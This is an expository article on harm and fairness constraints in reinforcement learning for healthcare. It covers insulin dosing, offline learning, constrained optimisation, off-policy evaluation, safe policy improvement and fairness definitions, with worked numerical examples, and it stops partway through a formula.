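# Fairness and harm constraints in reinforcement learning for healthcare and other sensitive decisions

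## Learning treatment policies from past records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. An algorithm learns from experience of situations, choices and results, and produces a rule for choosing that should do well over the long run. Medicine involves many such sequences. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) found 21 studies of the method in intensive care from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug doses. Health services also ration appointments, monitoring and outreach calls over time, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats these allocation problems as part of the same field.

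These decisions can injure people or serve some groups worse than others. Researchers studying harm and fairness constraints try to define limits on those effects precisely enough for an algorithm to follow, and to check whether a learned rule stays within them.

### One patient on insulin

In type 1 diabetes the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that helps move glucose out of the blood. People with the disease inject it, usually before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood glucose high (hyperglycaemia). Too large a dose pushes it low (hypoglycaemia), which is the more urgent danger: severe episodes can triple a person's five-year mortality rate. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built an example around the formula that tells patients how much to inject:

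dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), meal size in grams of carbohydrate, and the dose in insulin units. CF and CR are personal settings, which a diabetologist estimates and revises every three to six months. If the reading is 170, the target 120 and the meal 60 grams, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 4 + 6 = 10 units. A CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5 give about 12 units. For the simulated patient in the study, the first pair of settings was close to the best available, while the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

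The vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this patient easily. The *state* is the patient's condition when a decision falls due, and the *action* is the dose. Each result earns a *reward*, a number that scores it. Thomas and colleagues converted each glucose reading to millimoles per litre (g, roughly the mg/dL figure divided by 18) and scored it like this:

reward = −(g − 6)² / 5 if g is below 6

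reward = −(g − 6)² / 10 if g is 6 or above

A reading of 3 therefore lowers the reward by 1.8 points, while a reading of 9, equally far from the ideal, lowers it by 0.9. A *history* is one day of readings, doses and rewards, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. In this example, it is the dose formula with particular values of CF and CR. In general, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s).

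The usual mathematical frame for all this is the *Markov decision process*. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the patient arrived there. The quality of a policy is its expected return:

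J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over every history the policy could produce, weighted by each history's probability. When γ is 1, all rewards count equally, as in the insulin study. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. In the standard formulation, learning means searching for the policy with the largest J.

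The Markov assumption requires the state to include everything from the past that affects what happens next. A glucose reading alone is not enough, because insulin keeps working for hours and the same reading calls for a smaller dose if an earlier injection is still active. In the simulations in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023), a fixed policy that gave the same dose at the same reading ended every test episode in hypoglycaemia, because doses from earlier, higher readings were still acting. A trained agent that dosed often around meals to bring the spike down quickly also frequently overdosed. When the decision-maker sees only part of the state, the problem becomes a *partially observed* Markov decision process. Levine and colleagues think this version may suit healthcare best, since a clinician works from symptoms and test results.

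### Why a hospital cannot learn by trial and error

Liu and colleagues compare a treatment policy with that of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, whose policy picks each move from the position on the board. A game-playing program can learn *online*, which means trying its current policy, observing the result, adjusting the policy and trying again. Its early policies are bad almost by definition, but a lost game hurts nobody. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) points out that an online learner for diabetes treatment could select dangerous doses during training, because it starts with a poor understanding of the patient and its training may be unstable. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy.

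The amount of experience needed is also a problem. Thomas and colleagues ran 44,000 simulated days, or about 120 years, to map how the expected return varies with CF and CR for one simulated patient.

*Offline* (or batch) reinforcement learning instead learns from a fixed set of records, without trying actions on anyone during training. The policy that produced the records is called the *behaviour policy*. In a hospital, it is the mixture of protocol, habit and judgement that clinicians used to choose treatments, and nobody may have written it down. Zhao's 2026 review still describes reinforcement learning in healthcare as usually offline.

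Researchers can reduce this difficulty with simulators. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MedGym, in which simulated patients generate the records, an algorithm learns from those records alone, and the finished policy then treats the same simulated patients. Trying a new policy on real patients is risky, so researchers first use the old records to estimate how well it would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation.

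Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To improve on clinicians, a policy must at some point do something they did not do, but the records show only what followed from what they did. Errors also compound. They cite a result for an unrealistically generous case, in which the records label the correct action in every state and the learner copies those labels with a small error rate ε. Over H decisions, and leaving aside a constant, the guaranteed limit on expected mistakes grows as H²ε when the data are fixed and as Hε when the learner can gather new labelled data under its own policy. With a 1% error rate and twenty decisions, those limits are 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes. The gap arises because one mistake can carry the patient into a state unlike any in the records, where further mistakes become more likely.

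### Prediction, single choices and sequences

Predicting a patient's outcome and choosing a treatment require different evidence, and much of the confusion about medical AI comes from treating them as the same task. A *prediction* model estimates an outcome, such as the chance that a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) will die. It doesn't recommend treatment, and using it as if it did can be dangerous. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give the example of patients with severe sepsis, who may receive fluids earlier than healthier patients and still do worse because they were sicker to begin with. A model that links early fluids with death may therefore predict quite well, but a policy that withheld fluids because of that link could kill patients.

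In a *contextual bandit* problem, the algorithm chooses one action per case based on the patient's characteristics and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next case. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* comes close to this form. Its system uses registry data to recommend one first-line treatment for each patient infected with the stomach bacterium, aiming to raise the eradication rate. The paper calls the method reinforcement learning, a term the field uses loosely enough to include it. The "what if" problem still arises, because the registry holds no results for treatments a patient did not receive.

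A sequence of decisions adds two complications, which Gottesman and colleagues stress. Each decision affects both the patient's later health and which treatments remain possible. Three yes-or-no decisions, say on ventilation, sedation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), allow eight courses of treatment. Ten allow 1,024, and few patients in any database will have followed a given one. The reward also has to account for long-term outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding only blood pressure targets could produce a policy that gives excessive doses of vasopressors and does long-term harm.

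The modeller partly decides whether a problem involves a single decision or a sequence of them. Thomas and colleagues drew one pair of CF and CR values for each day and scored the day as a whole, which turned a series of mealtime doses into something close to a single daily choice. This makes the statistics much easier, but the policy can respond to events during the day only in the ways the dose formula already allows.

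### What an average can hide

Two dosing rules with invented results show how the insulin reward can favour a dangerous policy. A cautious rule keeps every reading at 10 mmol/L (about 180 mg/dL), with a penalty of 1.6 points per reading. An aggressive rule puts nine readings in ten at 8 and the tenth at 3, which is about 54 mg/dL and dangerously low. Its average penalty is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.54 points. The aggressive rule lowers average glucose from 10 to 7.5 and has a much higher expected return, despite the dangerous lows. The reward function penalises lows more heavily, but not enough to make the cautious rule score better. That would require a penalty for lows almost seven times as large, and its designer could work out the figure only by knowing in advance how often each rule produces lows.

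Chance can also lead an algorithm to choose a harmful policy. Thomas and colleagues gave a standard algorithm 27 candidate ranges for CF and CR and had it pick the one with the highest estimated return. It often picked a range that increased hypoglycaemia, despite the double penalty, because returns vary so much from day to day that a bad range can look good for months. With about 75 days of data, the algorithm's choices were safe at least 95% of the time, though this result is for only one simulated patient. More data would not fix the invented example above, where the aggressive rule scores higher even when every number is exactly right.

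Averages over people similarly conceal harm. If a new policy raises the return by 2 points for ninety patients and lowers it by 10 points for another ten, the average rises by 0.8, and a learner that maximises expected return will prefer the new policy. A related problem appeared in a trial of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is hard to dose correctly. *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) compared a dosing algorithm that used genetic information with one that used only clinical facts. According to a summary by the medical news site MDedge, patients spent 45.2% of the first four weeks in the desired range of clotting with the genetic algorithm and 45.4% without it. Black patients, however, spent significantly less time in range with the genetic algorithm. The trial did not involve reinforcement learning, but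 someone who looked only at the overall averages would have concluded that the choice of algorithm did not matter.

These cases are the reason for separating an *objective* from a *constraint*. An objective ranks policies, and any loss on one part of it is acceptable if the gain elsewhere is big enough. A constraint removes policies from consideration whatever their other merits:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

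Here C(π) is the expected amount of some specified harm under the policy, and d is the most the user will accept. If C is the share of readings at or below 54 mg/dL and d is 1%, the aggressive rule is excluded. Clinical targets for people who wear glucose monitors already take roughly this form. Glucose should be between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70% of the time and, as a separate requirement, below 70 mg/dL less than 4% of the time. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be represented only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can then violate them in exchange for reward elsewhere.

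Good behaviour in testing does not guarantee safe behaviour either. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* reports that one of its agents never ended a test episode in hypoglycaemia, but cautions that no constraint enforced this, so it is not guaranteed.

### Defining a limit, enforcing it and checking it

The constraint C(π) ≤ d does not specify what C should measure, and no algorithm can determine that. For insulin, the limit could be the amount of hypoglycaemia under the present settings or a fixed ceiling. Thomas and colleagues allow for both. The choice matters most where present care is poor, because a limit based on that care permits a good deal of harm. Fairness is more contested. Zhao observes that equality of action, opportunity, benefit and health outcome imply different policies, especially when resources are scarce. The warfarin trial used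 the same algorithm for every patient in the genetic arm, but the results still differed by race.

Once someone has chosen the limit, holding an algorithm to it is an engineering and statistical problem. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, or cap the expected cost as in the formula above. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced, limit the probability of returning a policy that breaks the user's constraint. These methods offer different kinds of protection. A cap on expected cost allows a catastrophe if it is rare enough, so Zhao thinks some clinical uses may also need limits on individual actions and a clinician with the authority to intervene.

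Hospital records also provide weaker evidence than the insulin study, in which the experimenters drew the daily settings at random from a known range. They knew exactly how likely each recorded choice had been, and every candidate policy lay inside that range. Clinicians do not record the probability that they would have chosen another drug, and charts often omit part of their reason for the one they chose. Small patient groups also leave few histories to learn from, and Zhao warns that a noisy finding of parity between groups is not evidence that a policy affects them equally. An algorithm can therefore satisfy its constraint in every calculation that the records permit and still violate it when used to treat patients.

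## The first ways to limit harm: penalties, cost limits and confidence bounds

The simplest way to discourage a harm is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a weight λ, and the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximizes J(π) − λC(π), where J is the expected return and C is the expected harm. Engineers call this a penalty or a *soft constraint*.

Take an invented choice between two treatments. Treatment A has an average benefit of 10 and a 0.02 risk of severe harm. Treatment B has a benefit of 8 and a risk of 0.005. Their penalised scores are:

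A: 10 − 0.02λ

B: 8 − 0.005λ

The scores are equal when λ is 2/0.015, or about 133. The algorithm gives everyone A if the weight is below this value and B if it is above. Raising the weight from 1 to 130 therefore has no effect, but raising it from 130 to 137 switches everyone to B and cuts severe harm by three quarters.

The designer can't work out the right size for a penalty without already knowing the risks, as with the penalty for low glucose in the insulin example. Thomas and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated hiring task, where they predicted applicants' ability from their CVs and penalised any gap between two groups in average prediction error. Keeping the gap to 0.1 required a penalty weight of about 4.9, which they could find only by generating far more data than an ordinary user would have. Half that weight left the gap well above 0.1, and double made the predictions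 needlessly inaccurate. They argue that the limit of 0.1 is easier to choose than the weight because it is in the same units as the prediction errors.

In reinforcement learning, the switch can be just as abrupt. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot ran up massive costs when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

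Penalties can also fail by chance. If 30 patients in the records received treatment A, there is a 55% probability that none of them suffered the severe harm. In that case the estimated harm is zero, and so is the penalty, however large its weight.

### A limit on the average

The alternative is the cap described earlier, C(π) ≤ d. A *constrained Markov decision process* builds it in by adding one or more cost functions, each with its own ceiling. Achiam and colleagues take the framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. Each cost adds up over a history just as reward does:

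C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

When the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy within the limits exactly.

Suppose the hospital sets d at 0.01 for the two treatments. Giving everyone A exceeds the limit, while giving everyone B uses only half of it. If a share p of patients receives A, the average risk is 0.02p + 0.005(1 − p), which reaches 0.01 when p is one third. The best policy under this limit gives A to a randomly chosen third of patients and B to the rest, for an average benefit of 8.67. No penalty weight singles out this policy, because at exactly 133.3 every mixture of A and B has the same score, and at any other weight giving everyone the same treatment scores highest.

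The usual way to solve such problems is with the *Lagrangian*, which combines the objective and the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

One can think of it as a game in which one player picks the policy that maximizes L and the other picks the nonnegative λ that minimizes it. λ again sets how heavily harm is penalized, but now the algorithm adjusts it after each round by adding α(C(π) − d), where α is a step size. If the result is negative, the algorithm sets λ to zero.

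With α at 2,000, λ starts at 0, where the best policy is A. A's risk is 0.01 over the limit, so each round of A raises λ by 20. After seven rounds λ reaches 140, where B is better. B's risk is 0.005 under the limit, so λ falls by 10 to 130, and A is best again. From then on, λ cycles through 130, 150 and 140, and the chosen policies are A, B and B. The average over the rounds approaches the mixture that uses A one-third of the time.

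*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses such mixtures to connect penalty weights with limits. If random mixtures are allowed, at least one policy is strictly inside the limit, and the limit rules out the unconstrained optimum, then every positive penalty weight corresponds to some limit and every limit to some weight. Here the limit of 0.01 corresponds to a weight of 133.3. The weight is also the rate at which benefit grows as the limit loosens, so moving d from 0.01 to 0.011 raises the average benefit by 0.133.

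### Who gets treatment A?

Among 1,000 patients, the lottery gives A to about 333 and leads to ten expected severe harms, compared with five if everyone received B. Whoever set the limit at 0.01 accepted those five extra harms, perhaps without realising it. The objective includes no reward for staying below the limit, so the optimal policy uses the whole allowance whenever more harm brings more benefit.

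One argument for the lottery is that every patient has the same 1% risk and the same expected benefit before the draw, and people often accept lotteries as a fair way to divide something scarce. But the only scarce thing here is the amount of harm the limit permits. After the draw, a third of the patients face a 2% risk, twice the stated limit, and their doctors know which ones. If a doctor thinks 2% is too much for a patient, another patient's low risk hardly justifies it. If 2% is acceptable, it's hard to explain why the other two thirds should not be offered A.

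Patients also differ in how they weigh a larger benefit against a small chance of disaster, so asking them seems better than drawing lots. If the records show medical differences between patients, the same optimisation would give A first to those who gain most for each unit of added risk, and lots would be drawn only for patients at the cut-off. A hospital that wants no patient's risk to exceed 1% has to apply the limit to each decision instead of the average. Everyone then receives B, and the average benefit falls from 8.67 to 8.

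A limit on average cost can conceal rare, severe harm. A 1 in 100 chance of an injury scored 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe scored 100 both have an expected cost of 0.01. A policy that gives a tenth of patients a 10% risk of that injury and the rest no risk also averages 0.01. Discounting is easier to overlook, but it reduces the weight of harm that occurs late. With γ at 0.9, a harm scored 1 that occurs twenty steps into treatment counts as only 0.12, so a limit of 0.01 would allow it in about 8% of patients.

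What C(π) measures depends on the choice of cost. If c is 1 on entering a dangerous state and the history ends there, the undiscounted C(π) is the probability of ever entering such a state. Risk-sensitive methods instead score a policy by its worst outcomes, for example by its *conditional value at risk*, the average result in the worst 1% or 10% of cases. Thomas and colleagues object that these methods don't let users choose from a broad range of harms and rarely provide practical guarantees about the policy they return.

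### Learning under a cost limit

The price-adjusting scheme broke the limit for its first seven rounds. In a simulation that hardly matters, but a robot or a patient would experience it. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to come close to meeting the limit. Their method, constrained policy optimization, estimates from the current policy's own data how J and C would change under a slightly different policy. It then takes the best step that keeps the estimated cost under d, with a cap κ on how far the action probabilities may move. They proved that the expected cost after each step is at most:

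d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so the guarantee is very loose. In experiments, the simulated robots stayed much closer to the limit than the guarantee requires, while the price-adjusting method sometimes overshot it badly during training. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the same step-by-step framework. But each step needs fresh data from the newest policy, which a hospital can't provide.

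Le and colleagues' algorithm learns from fixed records. In each round it finds the best policy for the current penalty weights, estimates that policy's costs from the records, and adjusts the weights. This produces a list of policies, from which the user draws one at random and follows it throughout. This is the treatment lottery again, though they note that one can pick the best single policy instead. They tested the method on a small grid with holes in the ice, using 5,000 recorded attempts. They limited the chance of falling in to 0.1, about three quarters of the rate in the records. The learned policy met the limit and reached the goal about as well as an online learner that ignored the limit. In a car-racing game, the method also met limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane, while a penalty method using the same weights did not.

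Their proof assumes that the records cover every situation any sequence of policies might lead to, and that a finite constant β bounds the worst mismatch between the records and those situations. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) call this a strong assumption in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. They note that nobody has a practical way to estimate β, which can be enormous or infinite when there is little data. They also note that a constrained Markov decision process requires the user to know the right limits beforehand.

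### Estimating a policy that nobody has tried

Maximising return and limiting cost from old records both depend on off-policy evaluation. *Importance sampling* does this by reweighting the recorded histories. A history counts for more if the new policy makes it more likely:

w = product over all steps of π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

estimate = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

Suppose doctors have been giving treatment A to 20% of patients at random and B to the rest, and the new policy would give A to a third. Dividing the new policy's probability of each treatment by the doctors' probability gives a weight of 1.67 to each recorded patient on A and 0.83 to each patient on B. The *effective sample size* is usually calculated as (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). For 100 patients, 20 of them on A, it is 90, so the reweighted data are about as informative as data from 90 patients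 treated under the new policy.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. It also works when the recorded state omits part of the patient's condition, as long as both policies use only what the record contains. However, its variance is high because the weights multiply at every step.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the new policy always prescribes one action in each state. A recorded history is usable only if every action in it matches the one the new policy would have chosen. With ten decisions, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, so about five of 5,000 histories are usable. The table compares this case with the milder change, in which the probability of choosing treatment A rises from 20% to a third at every decision.

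| Decisions per history | Usable histories out of 5,000, coin toss to fixed policy | Effective sample size out of 5,000, A raised from 20% to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 156 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,740 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 610 |
| 50 | practically none | 26 |

With only around five usable histories, the estimated survival rate can exceed 100%. Let R be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Each matching history has a weight of 1,024, so each matching patient who survives adds about 20 percentage points to the estimate. If seven matching patients survive, the estimate is 143%.

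Several other estimators accept some bias, or rely on a model, to reduce this variance. Jiang and Li (2015) compare the main ones in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. A step-wise version of importance sampling weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. It remains unbiased and has somewhat lower variance, but the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This lowers the variance and keeps the survival estimate from exceeding 100%, but it introduces a bias that shrinks as data accumulate. For example, with a single history the weight cancels out, and the estimate is that history's return, whatever the new policy would have done.

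One can also avoid weights by fitting a model of how patients respond and running the new policy in it. The resulting estimate has low variance, but its bias may be large if the model has the wrong form, and Jiang and Li stress that one generally can't tell from the data how large the bias is.

The *doubly robust* estimator begins with a model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision it is:

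estimate = predicted value under the new policy + w × (actual reward − predicted reward)

Suppose the new policy gives everyone A, the old one gave A to one patient in five, and the model predicts a benefit of 9 from A. A patient who received A and gained 10 contributes 9 + 5 × (10 − 9) = 14, and each patient who received B contributes 9. With one patient on A and four on B, the average is 10. Ordinary importance sampling also gives 10, but it averages one value of 50 and four zeros, so its estimate varies much more from sample to sample.

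For longer histories, Jiang and Li apply the correction at each step, working back from the last. The estimator remains unbiased if the old policy's probabilities are known and the model is fitted to separate data. In a hospital, those probabilities usually have to be estimated too. The bias then disappears in large samples if either the probabilities or the model is right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. A better model reduces the variance, but even a perfect one can't remove the part that comes from random outcomes, and the squared weights still multiply from step to step. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) presents a variant that avoids the long product of weights by using the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state, but that ratio also has to be estimated.

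*Fitted Q-evaluation*, which Le and colleagues introduced, uses no importance weights. It trains a regression to predict the total future cost of taking an action in a state. In each round, the training target for a recorded decision is:

recorded cost + γ × predicted cost of the new policy's action in the next recorded state

Each round extends the prediction one decision further into the future. The variance is usually much lower than with importance sampling, and in the car-racing game this was clearly the most accurate method tested. The estimate is biased if the regression can't represent the true costs. It can also be badly wrong where the records rarely contain the new policy's choices, because the regression has to extrapolate. The upper bound on the error grows with the square root of the coverage constant β.

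### A lower bound on return

None of these estimates tells a user how likely it is that the new policy is actually worse than the old one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, addressed this by computing a lower bound: a figure that the new policy's expected return exceeds with confidence 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, the procedure gives a bound that is too high at most one time in twenty. A textbook inequality gives a bound of this kind:

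lower bound = average weighted return − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The formula gives a poor lower bound when b, the largest value a weighted return could take, is very large. One test used mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. The data were 100,000 histories of twenty steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion, so the formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

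Their solution was to cap every weighted return at a value c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original average. They used a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154.

The cap is safe because it makes a policy look worse than it is. If the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, importance sampling leaves out the histories with that action, which also underestimates any return that can't be negative. But if the return measures harm, with zero meaning none, an underestimate makes the policy look safer than it is. A user who wants to bound harm can avoid this by scoring the absence of harm, for instance 1 for a history without a severe injury and 0 for a history with one.

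The second test used a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which a policy chose between two kinds of advertisement over twenty visits. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one earned 0.086, about 12% more. Establishing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took about two million histories, which was feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

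The same three researchers turned the bound into a learning algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user chooses δ and a minimum acceptable return, such as the current policy's return. The algorithm sets aside four fifths of the histories and uses the remaining fifth to find one promising candidate policy. It then uses the histories it set aside to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise, it outputs "No Solution Found".

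The algorithm tests only one candidate because repeated tests would undermine the guarantee. If twenty bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%. To avoid choosing a candidate that looks good only by luck, the algorithm can also restrict its search to blends of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, an equal blend takes it between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the new policy.

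Thomas and colleagues compared the capped bound with two methods that need less data. A t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average varies. On the mountain car benchmark, the capped bound needed about 900 histories to certify an improvement, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50. In these tests, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed were worse, against the 5% allowed, but only the capped bound is proven to stay within that limit. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples with learned models, which reduces the data needed further but also gives up the strict guarantee. All of these methods assume that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that the stated confidence is only approximate if patients or treatments change.

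### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Another approach, SPIBB, avoids importance weights by limiting where the new policy may differ from the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes the method, which counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. The algorithm can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions.

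Imagine a state in which doctors choose among three drugs:

| Drug | Old probability | Patients in the records | Estimated value | SPIBB probability, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 200 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 0.3 | 120 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 0.2 |

An ordinary algorithm would give everyone drug Z based on four patients. SPIBB leaves Z at 20% and moves everyone else to Y. A variant also lets the new policy use a poorly documented action *less* than before, so it would drop Z if those four patients had done badly. The variant has no proof of safety but did better in most of the paper's experiments.

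In one of these, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid on which its moves sometimes took it in an unintended direction. The old policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and averaged the returns of the worst 1% of the learned policies. Ordinary batch learning improved on the old policy on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because a few actions appeared only once or twice. The SPIBB variant outperformed the old policy even in the worst 1%. A rival method that penalised rarely seen actions worked very well with a penalty of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary batch learning, and at 0.004 the agent stayed in the middle of the grid instead of heading for the goal.

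SPIBB does less well when the starting policy is poor. On randomly generated problems with such a policy, ordinary batch learning was safe and performed better, while SPIBB was too cautious until data were plentiful. With a very good starting policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe.

The theorem behind SPIBB guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by at most ζ. If the range of returns is fixed, ζ grows in proportion to the planning horizon, whereas the amount of data that importance sampling needs can grow exponentially. But for practical thresholds, ζ is far too large to be useful. For the grid's 25 states and four actions, with γ at 0.95, δ at 0.05 and N at 20, ζ is more than 100, although no return on the task can exceed 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such thresholds is therefore experimental. The method also depends on the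 Markov assumption, so if the chart omits something important about patients, 200 recorded cases can all be misleading in the same way.

Two extensions make safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping more practical. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict threshold with a budget, so the policy can change a little where the data are uncertain and more where they are not. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addresses cases where the behaviour policy is unknown, as it usually is when people made the decisions. It estimates that policy from the same data and proves that a guarantee relative to the true policy still holds.

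### Harms that the return does not measure

High-confidence improvement and SPIBB both guarantee that the new policy will be no worse than the old one, or not much worse, as measured by the return. That guarantee doesn't cover harms the return leaves out. Suppose a hospital currently gives everyone treatment B, and the return counts only benefit. Switching everyone to A raises the return from 8 to 10, but it also raises severe harms from 5 to 20 per 1,000 patients. With enough records of patients on A, the switch passes either check, and more data make it pass more reliably.

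Adding a penalty for harm to the return brings back the original problem of choosing the right weight. With a weight of 100, A scores 8 and B scores 7.5, so A still passes. A would fail only with a weight above 133. The confidence bound protects patients from errors in estimating the return, but not from a weight that is too low.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) say in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that the earlier guarantees cover only one kind of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the main objective. Their method lets the user define and test a harm separately, as they did with low blood sugar in the simulated insulin patient. Satija and colleagues do something similar for SPIBB, using several rewards. If the hospital required high confidence that severe harm would not rise above its present 0.005, A would fail the test however large its benefit.

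## Defining fairness when decisions have delayed effects

A limit on unfairness requires a comparison, whereas a limit on severe injuries requires only a count. Researchers have compared options, decisions and long-term results, and each comparison can favour a different policy. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) compares options. It adapts a rule that Joseph and others had written for bandit problems, which forbids an algorithm from favouring an option over one with a higher expected immediate reward. In a sequence of decisions, that rule would forbid sacrificing immediate reward for a larger gain later, so the paper compares the options' long-term values instead.

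Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A learning algorithm is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it obeys this rule in every state and every round:

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a) ≥ P(a′)

P is the probability that the algorithm gives to each action. It follows that equally valuable actions must have equal probabilities.

A clinic with one free appointment a day can offer it to a patient from group A or group B. Under this rule, the clinic may favour group B only if appointments for group B have the higher long-term value. The rule protects patients because each action corresponds to a group of patients. If the actions were insulin doses, the rule would only compare doses with each other, not groups of patients.

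Jabbari and colleagues also define two weaker versions. *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the probability of a worse action exceed that of a better one by at most a small amount α. *Approximate-action fairness* lets the algorithm choose a worse action with any probability, provided its value is within α of the better one's.

### Why the rule slows learning

A chain of n states shows how exact fairness can slow learning. In each state, the action R moves the learner to the next state and the action L sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. The learner observes that reward only when it reaches the last state. If the reward there is 0.5, L and R are equally valuable everywhere, so favouring either would be unfair. Until it reaches the end, a fair learner therefore has to choose L and R with equal probability in every state.

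A learner that chooses between L and R by coin toss needs n − 1 Rs in a row to reach the end of an n-state chain, which takes 2ⁿ − 2 tosses on average. That is 2,046 tosses for 11 states, about 2.1 million for 21 and about 2.1 billion for 31. A learner free to keep choosing R would need 10, 20 or 30 steps. If there are k actions and only one leads onward, the time grows as kⁿ.

Approximate-choice fairness helps only a little. If α is 0.1, the learner may choose R 55% of the time, which cuts the average for 21 states to about 350,000 steps. Approximate-action fairness helps much more, because discounting makes distant rewards too small to make one action better than another by more than α. The learning time then grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter after discounting, instead of with the number of states.

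Jabbari and colleagues built an algorithm, Fair-E3, that satisfies this weaker rule. In an unfamiliar state, it acts uniformly at random for a stretch of steps, which is always fair. It repeats this until it can estimate the value of every action in that state. In a familiar state, it discards any action whose estimated value is more than α below the best. It then plans with the remaining actions, either to reach an unfamiliar state or, if it is unlikely to reach one, to collect reward. Faster algorithms usually favour actions they have seldom tried, which often breaks the rule.

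Fair-E3's guarantee is polynomial in the number of states, but it is still enormous. The bound on learning time includes this factor:

k^(1/(1−γ) + 5) / (1 − γ)¹²

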